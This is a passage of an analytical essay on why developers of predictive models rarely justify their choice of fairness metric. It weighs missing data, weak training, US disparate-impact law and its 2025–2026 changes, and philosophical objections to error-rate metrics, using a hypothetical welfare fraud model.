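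Vendors often have even less demographic data. Andrus and colleagues found that companies selling to other businesses had very limited access to sensitive data of any kind, so a firm that builds a fraud model might never learn any claimant's ethnicity. Toolkits don't solve this, because the fairness methods in all six that Andrus and colleagues list, including Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, require demographic data. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) sorts techniques for incomplete data into six types, but a team would have to know about them and judge which to trust.

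The problem persists in products now in use. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes how a company tested software that helps decide whether an insurer will approve a treatment in advance. The company used 7,166 cases and took patients' characteristics from their medical documents. Most documents gave sex and age, which allowed reliable comparisons, but race and socioeconomic status were often missing because doctors rarely record them in these requests.

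The law in the European Union has recently become less of an obstacle. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, allows developers and users of AI systems in general to process specially protected data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The earlier permission covered only developers of high-risk systems. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, developers and users must first consider using non-sensitive or synthetic data, and the change does not require anyone to test for bias. If the welfare office has never asked claimants about their ethnicity, it would still have to start asking to get the data.

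Missing data can explain why a developer reports no number for a group, but it explains less well why the developer gives no reasons for its choices. A team without ethnicity data can still write that it compared men with women, and that it also wanted to compare ethnic groups but lacked the data.

### Groups too small to compare

Complete records don't help much if a group is very small. Suppose a minority group has 800 claimants, of whom 5%, or 40 people, commit fraud. The model catches 24 of the 40, a true positive rate of 60%. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate r among n people is roughly

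1.96 × √(r × (1 − r)/n),

which comes to 15 percentage points. The model's underlying true positive rate for this group could plausibly be anywhere between 45% and 75%. The group also has 760 honest claimants, and if the model wrongly flags 24 of them (3.2%), the margin is only 1.2 points. The office could therefore report a fairly precise false positive rate but only a vague true positive rate. Even this assumes that it knows about all 40 frauds.

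Some tests involve far fewer people. A researcher who worked on chatbots told Holstein and colleagues that the team recruited eight or ten participants at a time for its user studies, too few to represent everybody. With so few participants, a developer may have a good reason to avoid the metric that would best suit the decision, and could state that reason in a sentence.

### Little training and little time

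Smith and Beattie point out that most practitioners have no training in ethics or philosophy, and two recent interview studies describe the consequences. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from June and July 2024 with 22 professionals at a large South American software company, who worked on four AI projects, including facial recognition and sign language translation. They described poor data on small groups, pressure to deliver, unclear metrics, a lack of specialised tools and little experience with bias among their colleagues. One said that great pressure for quick results had got in the way of analysing bias critically.

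Their testing was mostly improvised. One team showed its system people with different skin tones and watched how it responded. Another interviewee checked for bias with accuracy, recall (the true positive rate) and precision (the PPV). These become fairness metrics only when a developer calculates them separately for each group and compares the results.

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners whose projects covered 23 countries. They recruited people without mentioning fairness, so their sample probably contains fewer fairness enthusiasts than Holstein's. The table shows some of their findings, and a person can appear in more than one row.

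| What practitioners described | Number out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Limited or no evaluation of fairness | 12 |
| Ordinary performance measures as a proxy for fairness | 11 |
| Explicit fairness metrics | 3 |
| No official documentation of fairness requirements | 10 |
| Fairness left out when weighing performance, usability and deadlines | 16 |

One participant said at first that a model for Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. But overall accuracy does not show how errors are divided between groups. The original fraud model would easily pass the 80% test because it classifies 90% of claimants in group A and 95% in group B correctly, or 92.5% overall, yet honest claimants in A are twice as likely as those in B to face a needless check. A model that never flagged anyone would also be right 92.5% of the time, because 92.5% of all claimants are honest.

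When Boufaied and colleagues asked about challenges in applying fairness, 12 participants mentioned data, four mentioned unclear definitions or metrics, and only one mentioned time. Deadlines may still be a major obstacle, because people may not feel short of time for a task they never planned to do. One participant who did not name time as a challenge said deadlines came first and fairness was the last priority.

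Neither study shows how common these problems are, since both are small and one covers a single company. They are also not fully independent, because Ronnie de Souza Santos worked on both. But they suggest that some practitioners don't distinguish fairness from accuracy, and so have not yet considered which fairness metric to choose.

### An experiment with toolkits

Interviews about obstacles depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues at Delft University of Technology instead asked 30 practitioners to develop a model and explain their work aloud. Twenty had already used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360, and the other ten had no practical experience with fairness metrics.

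All 30 participants worked on a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The experienced participants could use the toolkit they already knew, while the ten beginners had none. The beginners then took a tutorial on one of the two toolkits and started a second task, predicting who would make heavy use of medical services. This let the researchers compare beginners before and after the tutorial, and compare people with different backgrounds on the same task.

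Beginners did not think about fairness on their own in the first task. After the tutorial, they discussed how their models might be unfair and how the metrics traded off against each other and against accuracy. This suggests that toolkits can help people who would otherwise overlook fairness.

However, six of the ten beginners, four of the nine more experienced participants and two of the 11 most experienced applied every metric the toolkits offered without considering what it meant or whether it was appropriate. They then declared a model satisfactory if certain metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values.

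How participants had learned about fairness seemed to matter more than which toolkit they used. Half of those who had learned about the metrics mainly through code looked at every metric without thinking about what it meant. But all ten participants who had spent more time with researchers or interdisciplinary teams judged their choices by the use case.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the software. The beginners had a tutorial, a second attempt and a long conversation with an interviewer, and no comparison group did both tasks without a toolkit. One said the discussion had changed their perspective more than the toolkit had. The participants were also volunteers working on an exercise, with no manager or client waiting for the result.

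### How a ready-made list can replace a choice

A toolkit presents its metrics side by side, which can make choosing seem unnecessary. Suppose the welfare office runs its original fraud model through the metrics that Majumder and colleagues collected from AI Fairness 360. The model would get a perfect score on at least five:

- the difference in true positive rates
- the difference in false negative rates
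- the ratio of false negative rates
- the difference in false discovery rates
- the ratio of false discovery rates

The false discovery rate is 1 − PPV and the false negative rate is 1 − TPR, so the five perfect scores reflect only two facts, equal PPVs and equal TPRs. In the same report, the false positive rates would differ by 3.5 points. A team that counted the good scores might conclude that the model was fair overall without asking whether a needless check is the most important harm.

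The list can also narrow what a team considers. For example, none of its metrics measures how long a fraud check leaves a claimant without money. Balayn and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which practitioners inappropriately redefined their task to fit the tools they had. More than half of the participants with more fairness experience worried about such effects, and one said that for many companies fairness was "just a small checkbox". Another took the opposite view and said practitioners learn from seeing so many options that there is no standard way to achieve fairness. Which reaction a user has may depend on whether anyone has explained that the metrics conflict.

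### Whether better support would close the gap

Free software has not solved the problem, so a lack of software may not be the main obstacle. Developers have had free toolkits since at least 2018, when Aequitas appeared. Yet the people whom de Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed in 2024 still complained about missing tools and metrics, much as Holstein's interviewees had. Of the 26 practitioners in the study by Boufaied and colleagues, one described using Fairlearn to examine the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The samples are too different to rule out progress, since Holstein's came largely from teams at major companies and the later ones did not.

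Defenders of this explanation can reasonably reply that software computes metrics but doesn't determine which one fits. Fairlearn can report a gap in false positive rates, but not that a check suspends someone's payments for weeks or that past investigations concentrated on group A. Those facts come from caseworkers, claimants and records that a developer may never see. On this view, toolkits have solved the easier problem of computing metrics, but developers still need training and people to consult for the harder one of choosing among them.

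The Delft results support the reply but also complicate it. Participants began to reflect on their choice of metric, without new data or training in philosophy, once the interviewers asked about specific uses and what different choices meant. Some developers may therefore already be able to give at least a basic justification if a colleague asks for one or a form requires one.

Other evidence fits the explanation poorly. Most of the clinical papers that Rountree and colleagues reviewed used patients' sex as a predictor, but none reported a fairness metric, so missing data can't explain the omission. In the survey by Putman and colleagues, most authors explained how their metrics worked but few justified using them. A lack of technical knowledge doesn't explain the missing justifications, but a lack of guidance might, because someone can understand a formula and still not know how to argue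 that it suits a particular decision.

Time is the hardest obstacle to assess because organisations decide how to use it. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, 21% of respondents said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36% said "not at all". A data science manager told Boufaied and colleagues that fairness would lose priority unless someone explicitly made it a product requirement. If a team has weeks to improve a model's accuracy but no time to write a paragraph about its fairness metric, the reason is probably what its managers or clients asked for.

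## The explanation from incentives and legal risk

Managers may have sound business reasons for leaving no time to write an explanation. Suppose the company that built the fraud model published an honest account of its metric: "We made flags equally reliable in both groups, and accepted that honest claimants in group A would face a check about twice as often." The welfare office bought the model to catch fraud and probably wouldn't pay more for this explanation. A journalist or a claimant's lawyer could quote it against both the company and the office. A developer could therefore understand the metrics, have good reasons for choosing one, and still keep those reasons private.

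Developers take a greater risk when they explain their choice of fairness metric than when they only report numbers. Because the common metrics conflict, developers who justify their choice honestly usually have to admit that some people would have done better under another metric. If they publish only a table of error rates, readers have to work that out for themselves.

### Ten interviews about incentives

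Reuel and colleagues conducted ten interviews in September and October 2025 to find out why developers report so little about the social impact of their models. One interviewee, who works on model design at an American company, said that bias received reasonable attention but wasn't a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". The interviewee added that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

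An evaluator at another American company also named compliance and reducing risk as motives for evaluation. A university researcher said that companies concentrate on toxic output because it can damage their reputation, and that they see less reputational risk in bias or unequal performance. That would make commercial sense, because anyone can post a screenshot of an offensive answer, whereas someone has to measure error rates to find a gap.

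The sample is very small. Only five of the ten interviewees worked at for-profit companies, three of them in the United States. The rest came from non-profits, universities and a civil society group. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, and the interview guide had interviewers show charts of the reporting trends before asking for an explanation. The remarks about politics and regulation came from one person, and they concern whether companies run and publicise bias tests, not whether they justify their choice of metric.

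Some interviewees gave reasons that fit a lack of know-how just as well. One said that most categories of social impact had no meaningful evaluations, and another mentioned a shortage of research staff. The timing also doesn't fit the political explanation neatly, because average scores for bias reporting had already fallen by the third quarter of 2024, before President Trump's election, and rose in the third quarter of 2025.

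### How a measured disparity becomes evidence

American law gives developers a more specific reason for caution. It recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intent. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which concerned a company that required a high school diploma or a passing test score for jobs that needed neither. In 1991, Congress wrote such claims into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

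A disparate-impact claim under Title VII has three steps, and a developer's fairness records could matter at each one.

| Claim | Who has to prove it | Relevant record |
|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparate impact | The applicant | Selection rates by group |
| The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The employer | Evidence that scores predict job performance |
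| The employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact | The applicant | Comparison with models the developer rejected |

A hypothetical hiring model passes 30% of men and 20% of women to the interview stage, a ratio of 0.67, well below the four-fifths benchmark. Before release, the team tested another version that passed 29% of men and 24% of women, a ratio of 0.83, but predicted job performance slightly less well. A team member wrote a memo explaining why the team kept the first version.

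A rejected applicant could use the memo to show the disparity and a less harmful alternative. The employer could also use it to argue that the alternative was not equally effective. Without the memo, the applicant would need to obtain the hiring data through the court and pay an expert to analyse it and look for a better model. Keeping no memo therefore makes the case slower and more expensive to bring, though the disparity could still be found. A good justification of a metric compares it with the alternatives and their drawbacks, which is close to what the applicant needs at the third step.

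The memo would also show that the company knew about the disparity, but knowledge alone does not prove disparate treatment. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that intentional discrimination means acting at least partly because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. A team that accepted a disparity for the sake of accuracy acted in spite of the harm, although the memo might still look bad to a jury.

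Employers are the usual defendants, but software companies can be sued too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant in July 2024 to proceed with claims against Workday, which sells applicant-screening software, on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers using it.

### Why correcting a disparity carries its own risk

A company that finds a disparity can't always fix it without legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a suit.

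Title VII also forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. This limits the use of some standard technical remedies for unfairness. For example, the method that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed for achieving equalized odds can require a different cutoff for each group, so a company that used it in hiring could break the law while satisfying its fairness metric.

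In *Ricci*, the Court left employers more room to make changes before a test is in use. It said they may consider how to design the test so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A developer who compares several models and releases the one with the smaller gap between groups is in a stronger legal position than one who changes applicants' scores afterwards.

The federal government now takes a stricter view. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, treats even race-neutral actions as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. Under that view, a note that the team chose a model to narrow a racial gap could be evidence against the company.

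A careful record can thus create legal risk for a company whether or not its team narrowed the gap. It shows that the team knew about a gap it left in place, and it may show that race influenced a decision to narrow one. Saying nothing gives the company's opponents less evidence to use, though it doesn't make either decision lawful.

### Federal policy since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to "eliminate the use of disparate impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. According to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*, he told agencies to give such cases lower priority and the attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides state laws on the subject. The law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact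 Liability* adds that agencies had to review pending investigations, lawsuits and consent decrees (court-approved settlements).

Employment policy changed first. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) reports that in September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines on hiring tests unconstitutional. It argued that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and that applicants must bring specific evidence of an equally effective alternative. If courts adopted this reading, fewer suits would succeed, but a developer's own comparison of rejected models would become more valuable to applicants who could obtain it. The Office also accepts that an employer's refusal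 of an equally effective alternative can support a strong inference that its stated reason is a pretext.

The EEOC has since sent a proposal to the White House for review that would withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The guidelines, adopted in 1978, contain the four-fifths rule, so withdrawing them would remove the best-known American fairness threshold from federal guidance.

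The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer credit, then stopped using disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The April 2026 rule was to take effect 90 days after publication, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports a second lawsuit to overturn it. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to remove all its disparate-impact regulations.

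The changes that matter most to the welfare office concern Title VI, which bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025. The Education Department rescinded its own standard in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar final rule from the Department of Health and Human Services. The Supreme Court had already ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private citizens can't sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations, which left enforcement to the agencies. An honest claimant in group A whose office gets its money from the health department has therefore lost the main federal route for challenging an unintended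 racial disparity.

### Private lawsuits and state law

Employers and their software suppliers still face disparate-impact claims. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that neither a president nor an agency can repeal a law passed by Congress, and Title VII expressly includes disparate impact. Private individuals can still sue under it, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not bind the courts.

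States and cities also have their own laws. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate Impact Liability*, a law firm's summary from 2025, lists New York City's human rights law and an Illinois law on biased AI in employment that took effect in January 2026. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they will keep enforcing them. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) reports that the guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and health care. A company that sells the same hiring model across the country may therefore face little federal pressure to look for disparities but still face legal action over them in some states.

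Federal officials have also challenged efforts to correct bias. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. Moriarty's (2026) *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* explains that the proposal responded to another executive order, which concerned state laws requiring changes to AI output. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects that the FTC treats attempts to remove bias as making systems less accurate and deceiving consumers. If that description is right, a developer who openly gave up some accuracy to equalize error rates might face a federal complaint, even though a state regulator would welcome the change.

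Employers therefore still face the threat of lawsuits, but more of it now comes from white men. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the EEOC's chair has encouraged white men to sue over diversity programmes they consider discriminatory. It also reports that workplace discrimination cases involving white men have increased, and that employers are more interested in analysing how their practices affect this group.

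### When testing helps a company

The law can also give companies a reason to test. California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring systems, in force since October 2025, treat anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant evidence in a discrimination case. The quality, scope and recency of the tests count, along with the results and the employer's response. Careful testing and a well-explained response can therefore help an employer's defense, while avoiding tests may weaken it. The regulations don't promise immunity, however, so test results could still hurt a company that found a serious gap and ignored it.

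Federal lending rules offer stronger protection but for a narrower set of tests. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, regulators and applicants generally can't obtain the results of a lender's voluntary self-test if the lender takes corrective action. The privilege covers only tests that create information the lender can't derive from its existing loan files, such as sending people to pose as borrowers. A bank that computes a fairness metric in the ordinary way, by comparing its credit model's error rates using past loans, would therefore usually not be protected.

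Many specialists still recommend keeping records. Dubravka Tosic, an economist who analyses data for discrimination cases, told Bloomberg Government that companies fight lawsuits "with documentation and data". Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, said decisions still need documented business reasons and warned against large changes in behaviour because a later administration could return to the old priorities. Both have a professional interest in careful compliance, but they also know what happens when a company has to defend itself. Their advice suggests that fear of lawsuits better explains why companies don't publish a justification than why they don't write one.

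### LinkedIn's published framework

Some companies have published their reasoning despite the risk. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), by Quiñonero-Candela, Wu and colleagues, describes the company's approach to fairness in its AI systems. It distinguishes equal treatment by the AI model from an equitable product, two aims that developers often combine. Making the product equitable may require measures beyond the model.

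LinkedIn chose a form of predictive parity for scores as its measure of equal treatment, in which a given score corresponds to the same chance of the outcome in every group. If a score of 30% corresponded to a 40% chance for women and a 30% chance for men, the model would underrate women, and a ranking based on it would place them too low. LinkedIn reasons that the model should hold everyone to the same standard, while the company pursues broader equity through product design.

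This is much closer to a justification than a table of results is, because it connects the metric to a view of what the model ought to do. It also counts against the idea that legal risk makes explanation impossible, since LinkedIn is an American company whose products influence who gets hired.

LinkedIn's choice may have been unusually safe to explain, however. A metric that requires the same standard for everyone is easier to reconcile with the ban on disparate treatment than one that requires equal selection rates, so a company that preferred demographic parity might have been more reluctant to publish its reasons. But LinkedIn had also discussed representation openly in 2019, when its researchers described a system that reordered recruiters' search results so that the gender mix near the top better reflected the pool of qualified candidates. They reported nearly three times as many searches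 with representative results and no harm to business metrics. The lack of harm would have made the system much easier to publicise, which supports the part of this explanation about rewards.

### Meta's settlement over housing advertisements

Meta adopted a public metric under legal pressure. In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued the company under the Fair Housing Act and settled the case the same day. The department alleged that Meta's tools for targeting and delivering housing ads on Facebook discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. Meta agreed to stop using one targeting tool, pay the act's maximum penalty of $115,054, and build a system to reduce disparities in who sees the ads.

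The resulting metric compares the people eligible to see an advertisement with the people to whom Meta shows it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience for an advertisement for a flat in Chicago but 42% of the people who see it, the gap is 8 percentage points. The metric resembles demographic parity, but its baseline is the audience the advertiser chose, so it doesn't correct for any skew in that choice.

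In January 2023, the two sides agreed on targets. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep the gap within 10% for 91.7% of the covered housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. An outside reviewer would check compliance, and the court would retain oversight until June 2026.

The case fits the interviewee's remark about regulation forcing evaluations. Meta runs one of the world's largest advertising systems and clearly had the technical skill to measure delivery, yet a public standard with deadlines came only after a federal case. The settlement is less useful as an example of justifying a standard, because a figure such as 91.7% looks more like a negotiated estimate of what the system could achieve than a conclusion about what fairness requires.

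Companies might hesitate to commit to a fairness metric because the government's legal position can change. In 2022, the Justice Department wanted Meta to adjust ad delivery using estimates of users' race. Four years later, the same department's lawyers argued in the employment context that decisions made to alter racial balance are discriminatory.

### How to distinguish fear from a lack of know-how

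Legal risk should affect developers who face American courts the most, but the existing figures don't show this. In the reports scored by Reuel and colleagues, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic described their bias tests in more detail than Mistral in France or Alibaba in China. American companies also attract more public scrutiny, which may outweigh the legal risk. In addition, a stereotype test on a chatbot is less damaging in court than a gap in hiring rates.

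Universities are another useful comparison because they have less to fear from customers or lawsuits. Reuel and colleagues found that academic developers' reports averaged 0.77 across all seven social impact topics, against 0.56 for industry, but they found no clear difference between academia and industry on bias in a regression. Fear of a discrimination suit also can't explain much of the silence about metrics that Putman and colleagues found in journal articles. A lack of reward might explain it, since journals may accept papers that leave this information out.

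The changes in federal policy could provide a better test. Disparate-impact liability gives companies a reason to look for disparities but also a reason not to publish what they find. If liability falls, companies should test less, and those that still test should feel freer to explain their metrics. Economists told Bloomberg Government that they had noticed fewer new clients for broad audits of employment practices in recent years, which fits the first prediction, though Camfield saw no major shift. Nobody appears to have measured whether companies explain their metrics more freely. Even if disparate-impact liability falls, companies could stay quiet because of the growing risk of claims over race-conscious decisions.

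The agencies changed their rules at different times, so researchers could compare lenders with employers and schools before and after each change. They could also compare companies in states that still enforce disparate impact with companies elsewhere. A smaller natural experiment began on 7 August 2026, when the FTC modified settlements that had required three automotive businesses to analyze disparities statistically (CBT News, *FTC ends disparate-impact discrimination claims, revises dealer compliance obligations*, 2026). Businesses that continue the analysis voluntarily presumably find it useful. Lack of know-how would be a poor explanation for any that stop, because they would already have had to learn how to do it.

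Reuel and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which would legally protect developers who report in good faith. These would test more directly whether fear stops companies from publishing their reasons. If the protection led companies to publish reasons they already had, then fear had been holding them back. Companies that had never worked out their reasons would have little to add.

Internal records would be the best evidence of which explanation applies to a company. One that fears publication should have memos, meeting notes or reports to its lawyers that discuss which metric to use and why, while one that never understood the choice should have at most a toolkit's default output. Lawsuits sometimes expose such records. But companies can commission tests through their lawyers and claim that the results are privileged, so those with the most to hide may be the hardest to tell apart from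 those that never considered the question.

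## The case that a fairness metric is often the wrong test

Some developers may leave out a fairness metric because they have concluded that none suits the case. Suppose the team behind the fraud model publishes no comparison of groups because it already estimates each claimant's risk as accurately as it can and investigates everyone above the same risk threshold. The team believes that this is what treating people fairly means and that equal error rates are irrelevant. Such a team isn't hiding anything and wouldn't benefit from a better toolkit. Several philosophers and statisticians defend similar positions.

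### A fair predictor that fails ten metrics

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden asked which metrics a predictor must satisfy to be fair. In his thought experiment, each person is randomly given a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to room A or room B. A predictor reads each person's label, reports that chance as a risk score, and predicts heads if the score is above 50%.

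Room A has 12 people with 75% coins and eight with 12.5% coins. Room B has ten people with 60% coins and ten with 40% coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labeled, ten of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal, but the predictions still turn out very differently.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| PPV | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
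| TPR | 9 of 10 (90%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| FPR | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Hedden's argument has three premises:

1. If a fair predictor can violate a metric, that metric is not necessary for fairness.
2. The predictor that reads the labels is perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant fact, and no other predictor could be expected to do as well.
3. It violates ten of the 11 metrics that Hedden considers, including demographic parity, predictive parity and both halves of equalized odds.

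So none of the ten metrics is necessary for fairness. Calibration within groups is the exception, because a 75% coin has the same chance of landing heads in either room. The conclusion goes further than the impossibility theorems, which apply only when base rates differ. Here the rates are equal, and the metrics fail because the coins in room A are easier to predict.

A natural objection to the second premise is that these predictions can't be unfair to anyone because nothing depends on them. Hedden replies that even if we attached prizes and penalties to them, nobody would be treated differently because of their room. He concedes that rooms are unlike races, which have a history of oppression and affect people's circumstances, but a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a metric is necessary for fairness.

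The counterexample is less helpful for interpreting a gap between real groups. If thousands of people were randomly assigned to the rooms, both rooms would have almost the same mix of coins, and gaps as large as those in the table would almost never occur. A large gap between 10,000 claimants in one ethnic group and 10,000 in another therefore has some cause other than chance, whether fair or unfair. Hedden accepts that violating a metric can be evidence of unfairness. The welfare office could use the argument to defend a model with unequal error rates, but not to justify never checking those rates.

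### Whether people are like coins

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) accept that Hedden's predictor is fair but deny that it resembles the models people worry about. A coin's label describes that coin alone, and anyone could verify it by tossing the coin many times. A fraud model, however, has to estimate a claimant's risk from the behaviour of other claimants. A car insurer could base a driver's premium on her own accidents or on those of other people her age, and many people would find the second method less fair.

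Viganò and colleagues argue that people have a moral claim to be treated as individuals, and that judging them by what others did infringes it. Good reasons can outweigh the claim, so a fraud model might still be acceptable if it prevents enough fraud. But this justification may depend on a condition, such as wrong predictions burdening different groups proportionately. Equalized odds, or another metric that Hedden rejects, might be that condition.

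This reply shows that a metric could be necessary for real models, but not that any metric is. Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which metric would make the burdens proportionate, and they acknowledge that some philosophers reject the principle they rely on. Hedden's second version of the thought experiment is also harder for them to answer. It takes any perfectly calibrated predictor of, for example, loan default and assigns the borrowers to rooms at random. The predictor could have learned from other people's data, yet it would hardly be unfair to anyone because of their room. In response, a defender of equalized odds would probably have to say that error rates matter between races but not between arbitrary rooms. That is plausible, but it depends on what is special about race, not on where the data came from.

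*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) challenges the one metric that survives. The usual case for calibration is that it makes a score mean the same thing whatever a person's group. Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups. In one of Hu's examples, a model gives some drivers a risk score of 10%. The true rate among drivers with that score is 3.75% for both young and old, so the score seems to mean the same for each age group. But the rate is 2.5% for young drivers with good credit and 5% for young drivers with bad credit. The calibration result doesn't establish whether a young driver with good credit should count as a young driver or as a young driver with good credit. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every possible group, because critics of any other predictor could define a group consisting of the people it got wrong.

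Hu leaves open whether calibration has some other justification, but the objection weakens Hedden's reason for treating it as an exception. Hu also warns against relying on simplified examples, in which people have only one or two characteristics and the problem of overlapping groups barely arises. This warning also applies to the example of coins in rooms.

### How equal error rates can do harm

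Statisticians have a more practical objection to some metrics. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that enforcing equal error rates can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Their reasoning starts with the costs and benefits of a decision. Suppose a fraud check costs the office and the claimant £100 in total, and catching a fraud is worth £400. For a claimant whose risk of fraud is r, the expected gain from a check is

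r × £400 − £100,

which is positive when r is above 100/400, or 25%. If the costs and benefits are the same for everyone, the best policy is to check every claimant above 25% and nobody below it. This policy also holds everyone to the same standard.

However, a single threshold will usually produce unequal error rates. A false positive rate depends on a group's whole distribution of risk, meaning how many of its members have a risk of 5%, how many 10%, and so on. Two groups with different base rates must have different distributions, so their false positive rates will generally differ too. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the error rate reflects many people whose risk is far from the margin, which is the threshold the office uses to decide whom to check. To equalize the rates, the office would have to use different thresholds for the two groups or worse predictions.

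Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrated the cost with the Broward County data from the COMPAS dispute. They estimated each defendant's risk of arrest for a violent offence and supposed that the best threshold for detention was 25%, which amounts to detaining four people to prevent one violent crime. The least costly way to equalize false positive rates was to detain white defendants at a risk of 17% and black defendants at 31%. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but that would widen the gap, and it goes on to describe the threshold for white defendants as too strict.)

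White defendants with a risk between 17% and 25% would then go to jail and black defendants with a risk between 25% and 31% would go free, although the best policy would do the opposite in both cases. Because most violent crime is committed by someone the victim knows, much of the harm from these releases would fall on black communities. Both groups could be better off under a single threshold.

Making the model worse can also equalize the false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel kept the 25% threshold but merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants into larger and larger groups and gave everyone in a group its average score. The rates became equal only when the AUC for black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than chance. By then, most of the black defendants still detained were there because they happened to be in a group with a high average score, rather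 than because they were especially dangerous.

A group's false positive rate can fall without any change in how the model treats its existing members. In the original fraud example, the model wrongly flags 600 of the 9,000 honest claimants in group A, or 6.7%. If a new rule made another 10,000 honest people in A file claims and the model flagged none of them, the rate would fall to 600 out of 19,000, or 3.2%, the same as in group B, but the original 600 people would still face a needless check.

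### Where the error-rate argument is weaker

The case for a single threshold depends on accurate estimates of risk. If investigators find more fraud in group A only because they look harder there, a score of 25% in A might correspond to a true risk of 15%, and a single threshold would be stricter for A. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this problem and suggest predicting outcomes that are less prone to it, such as arrests for violence instead of arrests for minor drug offences. Switching to equalized odds wouldn't help, because false positive rates are calculated from the same records.

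The harm may not be equal either, because suspending payments does more damage to a family with no savings. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that such differences could justify separate thresholds. They also describe how a bank could discriminate while keeping its scores calibrated. By scoring applicants only on neighbourhood and ignoring their income and credit history, it could turn away nearly all black applicants because they live in areas with more defaults. Comparing error rates would show that the bank rejected far more creditworthy black applicants than white ones. The gap wouldn't prove discrimination, but it would be a reason to examine how the bank produced the scores.

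Passing a metric can also be misleading. Ferrara describes how a model might favour a group on one characteristic and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel out and the model satisfies demographic parity despite treating the groups differently.

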